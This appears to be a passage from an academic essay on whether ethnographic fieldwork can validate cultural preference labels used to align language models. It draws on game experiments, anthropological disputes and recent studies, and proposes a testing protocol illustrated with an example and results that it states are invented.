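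### Play and conduct among the Tsimane

The games in Kenya show that local meanings affect choices, but not that a person's choices in a game reveal how they behave in everyday life. *Collective Action in Action* (Gurven and Winking, 2008) tested whether they do among the Tsimane, who live by farming, fishing, hunting and gathering in lowland Bolivia.

Gurven and Winking compared how people in one village played two economic games with how they behaved in everyday life. In the dictator game, 38 people decided how to divide money, and in the ultimatum game, 36 made offers, with about a day's wages at stake. The researchers observed how much the players worked on a community well, what share of their food they gave away, how many people they spent time with, how much they visited others, and how much beer they provided and drank at gatherings. In another village, they compared contributions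 to a feast with decisions in a game in which a third player could pay to punish someone for an unfair division.

Gurven and Winking made 13 comparisons between the size of people's offers and their conduct. Only two were statistically significant, even at the lenient threshold of 10 per cent. People who gave away more of their food offered more in the ultimatum game, and people who took part in more beer parties gave less in the dictator game. The researchers also compared conduct with the smallest offer a player would accept, and found no relationship in any of seven comparisons. At that threshold, we would expect about two significant results in 20 by chance, and neither result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

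The samples were too small to rule out a moderate relationship. If the true correlation between offers and conduct were 0.3, a study of 36 people would detect it at the usual 5 per cent threshold less than half the time. But an earlier study of the Aché also found no relationship between sharing food and generosity in games, so the Tsimane result is not isolated. Gurven and Winking conclude that the circumstances of a decision may matter more than a stable tendency to be generous.

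This seems to conflict with the finding that games often reflect everyday life, but Henrich and colleagues mainly compared groups, while Gurven and Winking compared individuals. Members of a group may know the same rule for a situation and apply it when a game reminds them of that situation, so the group's average reflects the rule. How far each person follows the rule at home can depend on many other things, such as how much food they have or how many relatives live nearby.

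Preference labels may work the same way. If most annotators in a region pick the response that tells a daughter to support her parents, the average may be good evidence that people there recognise the duty. But the annotators who picked that response may not send more money home than those who didn't. A developer who used the labels to infer an individual user's values could be wrong even if the average was right.

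Gurven and Winking could compare players' choices with their conduct because researchers had watched who shared food and who worked on the well. Interviews could not easily have replaced this fieldwork, since the players' own reports could have had the same bias as their play.

### When ethnographers disagree

The game studies support the premise that fieldwork can recover meanings, at least in some cases. The main objection is that ethnographers often disagree about the same people. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, an earlier account of the 15-society project, argue that ethnography can provide only "circumstantial evidence about human motives". They point to long-standing disagreements among scholars of culture and history as proof that many theories of human action fit the ethnographic record. If they are right, an ethnographer who validated a dataset would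 be checking one uncertain interpretation against another.

Two anthropologists famously disagreed about Tepoztlán, a town in Mexico. Robert Redfield lived there in 1926 and 1927 and described a largely harmonious community. Oscar Lewis began a new study in 1943 and found fear, envy, distrust and conflict over land. If each had received a preference dataset from the town, Redfield might have interpreted a choice to share as solidarity, while Lewis might have interpreted it as fear of envious neighbours.

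Redfield later suggested that he and Lewis had started with different questions. He had wanted to know what the people of Tepoztlán enjoyed, while Lewis had wanted to know what they suffered from. Both accounts could then be partly right. Neighbours may sincerely value cooperation and still cheat one another, and a researcher who asked about only one side would miss the other. This helps explain the disagreement, but it also means that an ethnographer's interests can influence the result.

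The dispute over Samoa was more bitter. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), Margaret Mead reported that adolescence was easier for Samoan girls than for American ones, and that many had casual love affairs before marriage. In 1983, after Mead's death, Derek Freeman published a long attack on her work. He described Samoan society as strict and competitive, and said it prized virginity and punished children severely. He later claimed that two young Samoan women had misled Mead by joking about their love affairs.

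Martin Orans examined Mead's field notes for *Not Even Wrong* (1996) and found that they did not support the claim that her informants had hoaxed her. But he also concluded that many of her own claims were too vague for any evidence to confirm or refute. This criticism is more useful than the hoax story to people who want to validate a dataset. If an ethnographer reports only that family duty "matters" in a region, no finding could contradict the dataset's labels.

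*Writing Culture* (1986), a collection edited by James Clifford and George Marcus, argued more generally that ethnographies are partial accounts, and that readers believe them partly because of how they are written. In one chapter, Vincent Crapanzano criticised Geertz's essay on the cockfight, the best-known example of thick description, for attributing thoughts and feelings to the Balinese in general without showing that any particular Balinese person had them. By this standard, the essay doesn't give readers enough evidence to check its interpretation.

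### What the disagreements imply

Mead and Freeman worked in different parts of Samoa, mostly decades apart, so defenders of ethnography can argue that some disagreement is to be expected. This helps only a little, because both wrote about Samoans in general. If their findings applied only to particular places and periods, they should have limited their claims accordingly, and so should the makers of national preference data.

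A better reply is that validating a label is a much narrower task than describing a whole way of life. Redfield and Lewis disagreed about the character of a town, but they would have had less room to disagree about whether a particular woman picked a response out of duty to her parents, or whether her neighbours would accept that reason. Orlowski and colleagues similarly recommend that developers define a specific context instead of aligning a model with a whole culture.

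There is some evidence that experts on small-scale societies can agree when the question is narrow. Henrich ranked the 15 societies by how much decision-making took place above the household. An outside expert, Allen Johnson, made his own ranking without knowing how people had played the games. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But political organisation is easier to observe than motives, and the two men probably relied on some of the same literature, so experts could agree much less about the reasons behind a preference.

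Henrich and colleagues think experiments can identify motives better than ethnography can. In an anonymous game that people play only once, nobody can earn a reputation or a future favour, so they infer that generous players value generosity for its own sake. But the Orma applied the rules of harambee to this kind of game. Some may have contributed because they valued the common good, and others because contributing is what people do in a harambee. Anonymity rules out some motives but doesn't show which of the remaining ones a player had.

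Disagreement isn't unique to ethnography either. Statisticians dispute whether scales of values are comparable across countries, and reward models differ in which of the same annotators' choices they fail to match. But other researchers can usually rerun a statistical analysis on the same data, while few can check an ethnographer's memory of a conversation. Ethnographers can reduce this weakness by recording who told them what and having a colleague interpret the same notes separately, but they can't remove it.

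### The defence of thin description

Some anthropologists also doubt that thicker description is always better. Qadri and colleagues cite Annelise Riles, who studied phenomena spread across many cultures and found it hard to describe them thickly. She warned that thickness has limits as an ideal and wanted anthropologists to consider what thin accounts could achieve. John Jackson defended thin description as a "baseline empiricism" from which an investigation can start.

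Riles's problem is especially relevant to preference data. Ethnographers have traditionally studied people who live or work together, but online annotators may be hundreds of miles apart and never meet. A researcher could spend a year in one annotator's town and learn a great deal about what that annotator's choice meant there, without learning whether another annotator at the other end of the country meant the same thing.

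Thin data are also better for finding patterns. An ethnographer in the factory worker's village would not notice that people in the north of the country prefer dutiful responses more often than people in the south, or that the preference disappears when the prompt is about a son. A large dataset can reveal both patterns. It can't explain them, but a fieldworker can use it to decide where to go and what to ask. Qadri and colleagues therefore want thick and thin evaluations to complement each other.

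Thin records can also help test an ethnographer's interpretation. Suppose an ethnographer concludes that people in the village see giving money to parents as a duty of daughters but not of sons. Annotators there should then pick the dutiful response less often when the person asking is a man. If they pick it just as often, either the interpretation is wrong or the choice between responses isn't measuring the duty. Fieldwork alone might not have revealed either problem.

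### How far the argument reaches

The premises do not establish the strong conclusion that only ethnography can support the value claim, and some of the evidence counts against it. Cronk learned enough about osotua from ten interviews to explain why people gave less when he named it, although he relied on years of experience to know what to ask. The Orma connected the public goods game with harambee on their own, so discovering the connection did not require another year of living among them.

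The argument does support the weaker conclusion that dataset makers need some evidence from the people concerned about what their choices mean. If the value claim is about shared meanings, and labels don't record them, the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Disputes among ethnographers don't undermine this conclusion. Freeman thought that Mead had misunderstood Samoans, and Crapanzano thought that Geertz had not shown what any Balinese person felt. Both criticisms assume that claims about a people's values need evidence from the people themselves.

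Oh and colleagues' demand for "ethnographic validation" is therefore too strong if it means years of fieldwork for every dataset, but reasonable if it includes shorter studies by researchers who already know the place. The fieldwork needed depends on the claim. An interviewer could learn in an afternoon that the factory worker calls supporting her parents a duty. To find out whether her neighbours accept that reason when her sister stops sending money, a researcher would do better to know the family and be in the village when the argument starts.

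## What an ethnographic test of a preference dataset would involve

Oh and colleagues leave ethnographic validation to others and don't say what it would involve. Orlowski and colleagues go a little further by recommending feedback from users of different cultures, ethnographic study of how people use AI in real situations, and repeated testing of a model's responses, but they give no protocol. A researcher who wanted to test preference labels would have to adapt methods from studies with other aims.

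### How 37 people judged images of their own cultures

Qadri and colleagues studied how people judge AI-generated images of their own cultures. Local research partners recruited 11 people in Pakistan, 11 in Sri Lanka and 15 in India, and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. Hindus, for example, are a majority in India but a minority in Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

Each participant wrote prompts from their own experience, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images and asked the participant whether each was a good representation. They deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants then joined workshops of about four hours, where they discussed the images, tried new prompts and talked about what they wanted such images to show. The researchers identified five dimensions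 of judgment from the comments and recordings.

| Dimension | What people were judging | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a real object looks right | Sri Lankans could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Whether something they expected is absent | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, showed no beaches |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to their own group or a neighbouring one | An Indian participant thought some saris looked northern, unlike Marathi ones |
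| Coherence | Whether the parts fit together and people would behave that way | Women at a press club, where women go to protest, seemed to be having a picnic |
| Connotation | What the image implies about people | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which suggested a Western stereotype |

A preference label doesn't distinguish these dimensions. Someone who rejected the press club image and someone who rejected the beards would produce the same label, although the first objected to an error about behaviour and the second to how foreigners see Pakistanis.

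Participants also disagreed about what made an image good. In Pakistan, they debated whether pictures of their cities should leave out stray cats and electricity poles. One participant defended images of women in traditional dress, saying that most women wear it in a bazaar. Another replied that one image in four could show a woman from a "modern society".

Some differences arose because people didn't know the customs in other parts of their own country. One Pakistani described ten days of celebrations for Nauroz in Skardu, including contests with eggs. A second celebrated it with music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A local reviewer could therefore reject an accurate label because she had never come across the custom.

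Participants could often tell that an image was wrong but struggled to explain why, saying only that "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". This is a problem for any test that relies on people giving reasons. It also counts slightly in favour of preference labels, because people can choose the better response even if they can't explain why. A fieldworker who knows the setting may be able to guess what the "vibe" is, but would have to check the guess with the person.

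These workshops were much shorter than long-term fieldwork, and the researchers couldn't compare what people said about their customs with what those people did. The researchers were studying how people judge images, not testing a dataset, so no result could have shown that a set of preference labels was wrong.

### From a diary entry to a value

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) used diaries to get closer to everyday life. For two weeks, 12 academic researchers noted occasions when a language model's response didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had wanted, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. One participant had asked for advice on protecting people who became distressed during a study. The model replied that excluding people in a mental health crisis would conflict with the participant's research approach.

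Participants then met in small groups for about three hours. For each incident, they considered what had happened, why it mattered and what was at stake. The organisers defined a value as a principle, commitment or quality that matters in someone's work, but didn't list any, because examples might have suggested answers. The group that included the participant with the distress question decided it wanted a model that would help its members work carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people.

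Values rarely came up explicitly in the diaries, but they became visible when something broke down or made a participant uncomfortable. A fieldworker may therefore learn more about an expectation when someone violates it than by asking people to list their values. But participants often found it hard to connect an incident to a value, so the exercise itself may have produced some of the connections.

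Diaries are still self-reports, and nobody watched the participants at work. Arzberger and colleagues recruited through personal academic networks, so the participants shared a profession more than a culture. They described responses they had found unsatisfactory instead of choosing between two responses, so this study didn't test preference labels either.

### A claim that could fail

A researcher could test a preference dataset by combining these methods with standard qualitative research practice. The protocol below is a proposal, and the example and its results are invented.

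Suppose a developer has national preference data from the factory worker's country. One prompt reads, "I work in the city and send most of my wages to my parents. I want to stop. What should I do?" One response advises the woman to keep supporting her parents, and the other tells her that her wages are her own. On this prompt and similar ones, annotators from the factory worker's home region usually prefer the advice to keep supporting the parents, and the developer concludes that the country values family.

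That claim is too vague to test, so the researcher and the developer follow Orlowski and colleagues' advice to define a specific context. They agree on a narrower claim, that annotators from three named districts who pick a dutiful response about sending wages home mostly do so because they think a grown child ought to support her parents, and that people around them accept this reason.

Before fieldwork starts, the two also write down what would count as failure. The researcher will ask annotators to repeat a sample of their choices and calculate the share that express the value. The first part of the claim passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is entirely above half, fails if it is entirely below half, and is otherwise undecided. The second part fails if people in the districts generally find the reason strange, or know it only as something outsiders expect them to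 say.

Half is an arbitrary threshold, though it is a natural reading of "mostly". The exact figure matters less than setting it before the researcher sees the results. Otherwise she could describe 35 per cent as "substantial support", and the developer could report that ethnographers had validated the data.

### Choosing places and watching first

The researcher next asks local partners which differences matter to people there. They tell her that landowning families depend less on wages than landless ones, and that some villages send daughters to the factories while others send sons. She chooses one village of mostly landless families whose daughters have left, one of landowning families whose sons have left, and the part of the city where the workers rent rooms. She includes the city partly because most of the annotators probably live there.

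Purposive sampling helps qualitative researchers find different meanings that a practice can have, but they would need a random sample to estimate what percentage of people in the region hold each one.

A fieldworker who speaks the local language then spends several weeks in each place, including at least one payday and a festival when workers come home. She doesn't show anyone the prompt or mention the dataset. If she did, people might discuss duty and independence in the developer's terms, and she wouldn't be able to tell whether they would have raised the subject themselves.

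In the landless village, she learns that people call the money "help" and dislike hearing it called payment. While she is there, a daughter stops sending money because her brother used it to buy a motorcycle. Some neighbours say the daughter has forgotten her parents, but more blame the brother. The fieldworker now has reason to think that the duty depends on what the family does with the money, which neither of the two responses mentioned.

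### Repeating the choices

The fieldworker now needs to speak to the original annotators. The developer may not know who they are, but the company that recruited them can pass on an invitation. If too few accept, she can recruit similar people from the districts. Their answers would show whether people like the annotators choose for these reasons, but not why the original annotators chose as they did.

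Suppose that 20 annotators agree to take part. Each repeats three choices in which they originally picked a dutiful response, including the choice about wages, for a total of 60 choices. The fieldworker presents the responses in the local language and reverses their order for half the participants. A second translator translates the text back into English to check that "help" hasn't become "payment". Annotators who first judged a pair in English also judge the English original on another day, because a choice that changes with the language may depend on the wording.

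The fieldworker asks each annotator to mark the words that most affected the choice. This technique comes from *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), in which representatives of five African communities evaluated AI-generated stories with pictures. They highlighted passages and parts of the images, sorted them into types of cultural marker and rated how much each influenced their judgment. They then scored the whole story from 0 to 100 for cultural alignment. Their evaluation is more detailed than a simple choice, but they worked within the researchers' categories, so it can't replace an open conversation.

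One annotator marks the words "your parents are counting on you". The fieldworker asks why they mattered and what would be at stake if the woman stopped, following the sequence that Arzberger and colleagues used. The fieldworker then changes details of the case. Would the annotator give the same advice to a son, or to a woman whose parents had a pension? Would her choice change if the dutiful response were curt and the other one kind? Would she criticise a stranger's daughter for stopping, or think badly of herself if she stopped and nobody found out?

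The fieldworker counts a choice as expressing the value only if the annotator stands by the reason and applies it to herself as well as to others. Participants in Re3Culture explicitly ranked the values behind their answers, but here the fieldworker has to infer the value from the conversation. She therefore also records the annotator's words and how confident she is in her own interpretation.

### In private and in company

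Qadri and colleagues had participants judge the images alone before discussing them, so that the group wouldn't drown out individual views. The same order suits a test of the wages label, because a private interview is better for learning whether someone sincerely holds a value, while a group discussion can show whether others accept it as a reason.

The fieldworker doesn't tell the group what anyone chose. She describes an invented woman who says she sends money home because a grown child ought to support her parents, and asks whether people there would accept this. Daughters meet in one group, mothers in another, and fathers with their sons in a third, because a daughter may not want to contradict her father. The groups meet together only if the daughters agree.

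In the landless village, the mothers say their daughters are glad to help. The daughters accept the reason too, but several say in private that they would keep more of their wages if they could do it without gossip. People recognise the duty, but some daughters meet it without fully endorsing it. The fieldworker would have missed this if she had spoken only to mothers or only to groups.

Discussion can also change what people think. Qadri and colleagues regard this as a strength, because participants learn from one another and notice more the next time. But it complicates a test of existing labels, so the fieldworker keeps the original private answers and records any later changes separately. She could also use the cultural consensus model to check whether the groups share one set of answers about who owes what.

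### Checking the interpretation

A second fieldworker, working independently, then talks to other families in the same places and reads the 60 interviews, with names removed, without knowing how the first fieldworker classified them. Ideally the two fieldworkers differ in ways that might affect what people tell them, such as gender or where they grew up.

As with ArabPref's reviewers, some of the agreement between them will be due to chance. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, report how two people classified ethnographic descriptions of rituals by whether participants sang, danced or moved together in other ways. The two agreed in 89 per cent of cases, but most features are absent from most rituals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

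kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their average kappa was only 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 for singing together and 0.25 for general movement, so even trained readers may agree on one feature of a text but not another.

Suppose the first fieldworker thinks that 21 of the 60 choices express the value and the second thinks that 24 do. They agree on 17 that do and 32 that don't, or 82 per cent of the 60. Given how often each says yes, they would agree on 53 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.61. They should publish this figure along with the 11 choices on which they disagree. Both fieldworkers accept 17 choices, and at least one accepts 28, which is still less than half.

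Both fieldworkers also look for people who don't fit their interpretation. If they think daughters have a duty to send money, they should look for daughters who stopped without being criticised. They find one whose parents had started to receive a pension. Her neighbours say she did nothing wrong but should visit more often. Together with the dispute about the motorcycle, this suggests that people recognise a duty to meet parents' needs, and that regular payments are only one way to do so.

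At the end, the fieldworkers take a summary back to the participants and ask what they got wrong. Some mothers object that the summary makes the duty sound like a burden on daughters alone, when sons also help by adding rooms to the family house. The fieldworkers check their notes and find that several sons in the landowning village did this, but hardly any in the landless one. They add both the mothers' point and what the notes show. Participants can correct an outsider's mistake, but they may also object to an accurate statement because it is unflattering, so the fieldworkers shouldn't accept a correction without checking it.

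### What 21 choices out of 60 would mean

The first fieldworker's full classification might look like this:

| Main reason for the original choice, or result of repeating it | Choices | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator thinks grown children ought to support their parents | 21 | Keep as evidence of the value, with its conditions |
| The annotator follows what others expect but doesn't endorse it | 11 | Relabel as evidence of a norm |
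| The response seemed clearer, kinder or more practical | 16 | Relabel as a preference for quality |
| The annotator thought the company wanted this answer | 5 | Remove |
| The annotator chose the other response this time | 7 | Mark as unstable |

Values explain 35 per cent of the choices, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 24 to 48 per cent. The whole interval is below half, so the first part of the claim fails.

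But the 60 choices came from only 20 people, so they aren't independent. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.3, the 60 choices contain as much information as 60/(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 37.5 independent ones. The interval widens to between 22 and 51 per cent, which just includes 50 per cent, so the result becomes undecided. If 20 choices had expressed the value instead of 21, the claim would have failed on this calculation too. The researcher should therefore also decide in advance how to allow for repeated choices by the same person. Neither calculation supports the developer's claim that most of the choices express the value.

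A test of this size provides some information about a group of similar labels, but very little about any one of them. If nine of the 20 choices about wages expressed the value, the interval for that pair would run from 26 to 66 per cent.

The fieldwork supports the second part of the claim better than the first. People in all three places accept support for parents as a reason, although they attach conditions to it. The labels are therefore a poor measure of a value that people in the districts do recognise. Without the fieldwork, the developer might have concluded from the failure of the first part that the value was absent.

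The developer could relabel the choices as the table suggests, to avoid counting a liking for clear advice as evidence of family duty. The developer could also add the conditions that people mentioned to the prompts. In one new version, the woman's parents depend on her wages, and in another they have a pension or her brother is wasting the money. New annotators could then judge each version. A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so it can learn that the better advice depends on the family's situation.

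The developer could also narrow the claim to say that people in these districts recognise a duty to support parents in need, and that the labels are mixed evidence of it. It would have to withdraw the original statement that the country values family, since the test covered only three districts and one kind of obligation. It could keep the data, which could still help to predict what users will choose.

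### Cost and automation

The most obvious objection to such a test is that it takes too long. If two fieldworkers spend four months on one subject in one region, a developer with data on ten subjects in each of seven countries would need 70 such studies, or almost 47 person-years of work. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that close engagement with local settings takes time and investment, and that it conflicts with the incentive to build things that work everywhere.

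A developer can reduce the cost by testing only the labels behind a value claim and by using cheaper checks first. The local reviewers who worked with Liang and colleagues rejected faulty pairs without any fieldwork, and an ethnographer need not investigate a pair that a resident can see is wrong. Most combinations of country and subject will still be untested, and developers should say which ones instead of treating one good study as evidence for the rest.

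*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models could remove part of this bottleneck. Large institutions usually rely on standard measures that leave out context, because until recently only people could produce and interpret thick descriptions. The paper proposes that a language model define what to look for in each new situation and how to score it, then apply this coding scheme to large amounts of text. Professional coders would check a sample.

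In the wages example, a model could sort thousands of annotators' written explanations by the reasons they mention. It might detect that explanations about sons use different words from those about daughters, a difference that two fieldworkers with 60 interviews could easily miss.

Goodall and colleagues tested a task of this kind and got poor results. Seven language models looked for 121 features in 567 ethnographic excerpts about rituals from 73 cultures. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision, the share of reported features that are really present, with recall, the share of present features that the model reports:

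F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a text contains 10 features and a model labels 20 as present, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 0.3, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.4. On the main set of 115 features, the models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models did fairly well on features that authors state openly, such as dancing or whether a ritual was a funeral, with scores above 0.6, but scores were below 0.3 on features that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort.

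Most of the models also tended to detect features that weren't there. In a test of values, this kind of error would favour the developer. Suppose a model correctly identifies 17 of the 21 choices that express the value but wrongly includes 12 of the other 39. Its count would be 29 out of 60, raising the share from 35 to 48 per cent.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For nearly all of the main features, the correct answers came from a single expert, so some of the models' "errors" could be reasonable readings. But the main problem is that even a more accurate model would have only the written record to work from. It could sort what annotators wrote or what a fieldworker noted, but it couldn't detect that a daughter fell silent when her father came in unless someone wrote that down. Models are therefore more useful for extending a field study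 than for replacing one. For example, they could find other labels that resemble the tested ones, and people could check a sample of those.

### Results that age and meanings that get lost

The results of fieldwork also go out of date. An Indian participant in the workshops held by Qadri and colleagues said that her mother and grandmother used to cover their heads, but women in the villages no longer did. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, cite research showing that values can shift considerably over time and that people express them differently in different settings. They add that people's preferences about AI depend on what the system is for. The factory worker might want a chatbot for family letters to respect her duty, but want one for financial advice to tell her how to save.

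An old result can still be useful if readers know its date and the use it covers. The developer could repeat a small part of the test every few years, or sooner if something changes the practice, such as a new pension or the closure of the factories. A repeat study would also have to consider the model's own effects. If daughters have received three years of advice from the model to support their parents, that advice may have produced some of the agreement the fieldworkers find.

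A more basic objection is that turning the findings back into labels strips them of their meaning. The fieldworkers learned that a daughter should help parents who need it, that nobody should call the help payment, and that a brother can forfeit his family's claim on her. A label records only that one response is better than another. Kommers and colleagues point out that what something means is a different question from how much of it there is. A count of 21 choices shows neither what the duty is nor how strongly each person feels it.

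Some of this loss is avoidable. The developer can put the conditions into the prompts and publish the fieldworkers' account with the dataset, so that people who choose or rewrite pairs can consult it. But standard reward model training uses only the prompts, the responses and the choices, so a condition that users never mention, or a "vibe" that nobody can put into words, won't change the score when it should. Orlowski and colleagues compare this to drawing a globe on a flat map, which always involves some distortion. Labels are still useful if the developer presents them as partial evidence of a value, just as a map is useful to people who know what it distorts.

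The fieldwork could also make the labels look more reliable than they are. Kommers and colleagues worry that a system may be presented as having escaped standardisation when the standardisation has only become harder to see. Marking a dataset "ethnographically validated" would encourage this mistake. The developer should state next to any such mark that the test covered 60 choices, 20 annotators and one subject.

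### Consent, payment and community control

Annotators need to give new consent before an ethnographer visits them and asks about their parents, because they agreed only to compare chatbot responses. The recruitment company should not lower their ratings if they refuse. The fieldworkers will also hear about people who have not consented, such as an annotator's brother. People in his village would still recognize him if only his name were changed, so the fieldworkers may have to alter other details or leave the story out.

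Researchers should pay people for their time at a rate that doesn't depend on their answers. In a poor village, a large payment can make it hard to refuse to take part, or cause resentment among families who weren't invited. Local partners can advise on the amount and on whether some of the money should go to a shared purpose. Arzberger and colleagues found that users don't always want to spend time correcting a model. They argue that taking part should be optional and that developers remain responsible for the harm their systems do. Developers keep that responsibility even after a village has checked a dataset.

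Individual consent doesn't settle who controls findings about a group. This matters particularly to Indigenous peoples, because outsiders have often collected data about them and used it without their agreement. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network that promotes Indigenous control of data, released the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles are unrelated to the CARE preference dataset.

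If the factory worker's region were home to an Indigenous people, collective benefit would require that its members gain something from the study, such as a model that works well in their language. Authority to control would give the people a say over what the researchers collect, who may use it and for what purpose. Responsibility would require the researchers to show how their use of the data supports the people's self-determination. Ethics would require the researchers to put the people's rights and wellbeing first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

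The principles concern Indigenous peoples, and not every village or region is an Indigenous community with its own institutions. Researchers can adopt similar rules elsewhere, but they first have to find out who can speak for the people concerned. If the village council controls the findings, older men may suppress what the daughters said in private. The daughters should therefore be able to withhold their own interviews, even if the council wants to publish them, and take part in decisions about the rest of the findings.

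There are also practical reasons to let people limit how others use the findings. Kommers and colleagues warn that a state able to analyse meaning on a large scale could monitor what people think. On a smaller scale, interviews about who secretly resents supporting their parents could do harm if an employer or relative obtained the records.

The parties should settle all this before training begins, because a developer can delete an interview on request but can't easily remove its influence from a model already trained on labels based on it. The agreement should state the deadline for withdrawing, who may reuse the data, and what happens if the community objects to the results. It should also allow the community to refuse the study. If the community refuses, the developer would have no fieldwork to support its claim that the dataset represents the community's values, and could not treat the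 refusal as permission to make that claim anyway.
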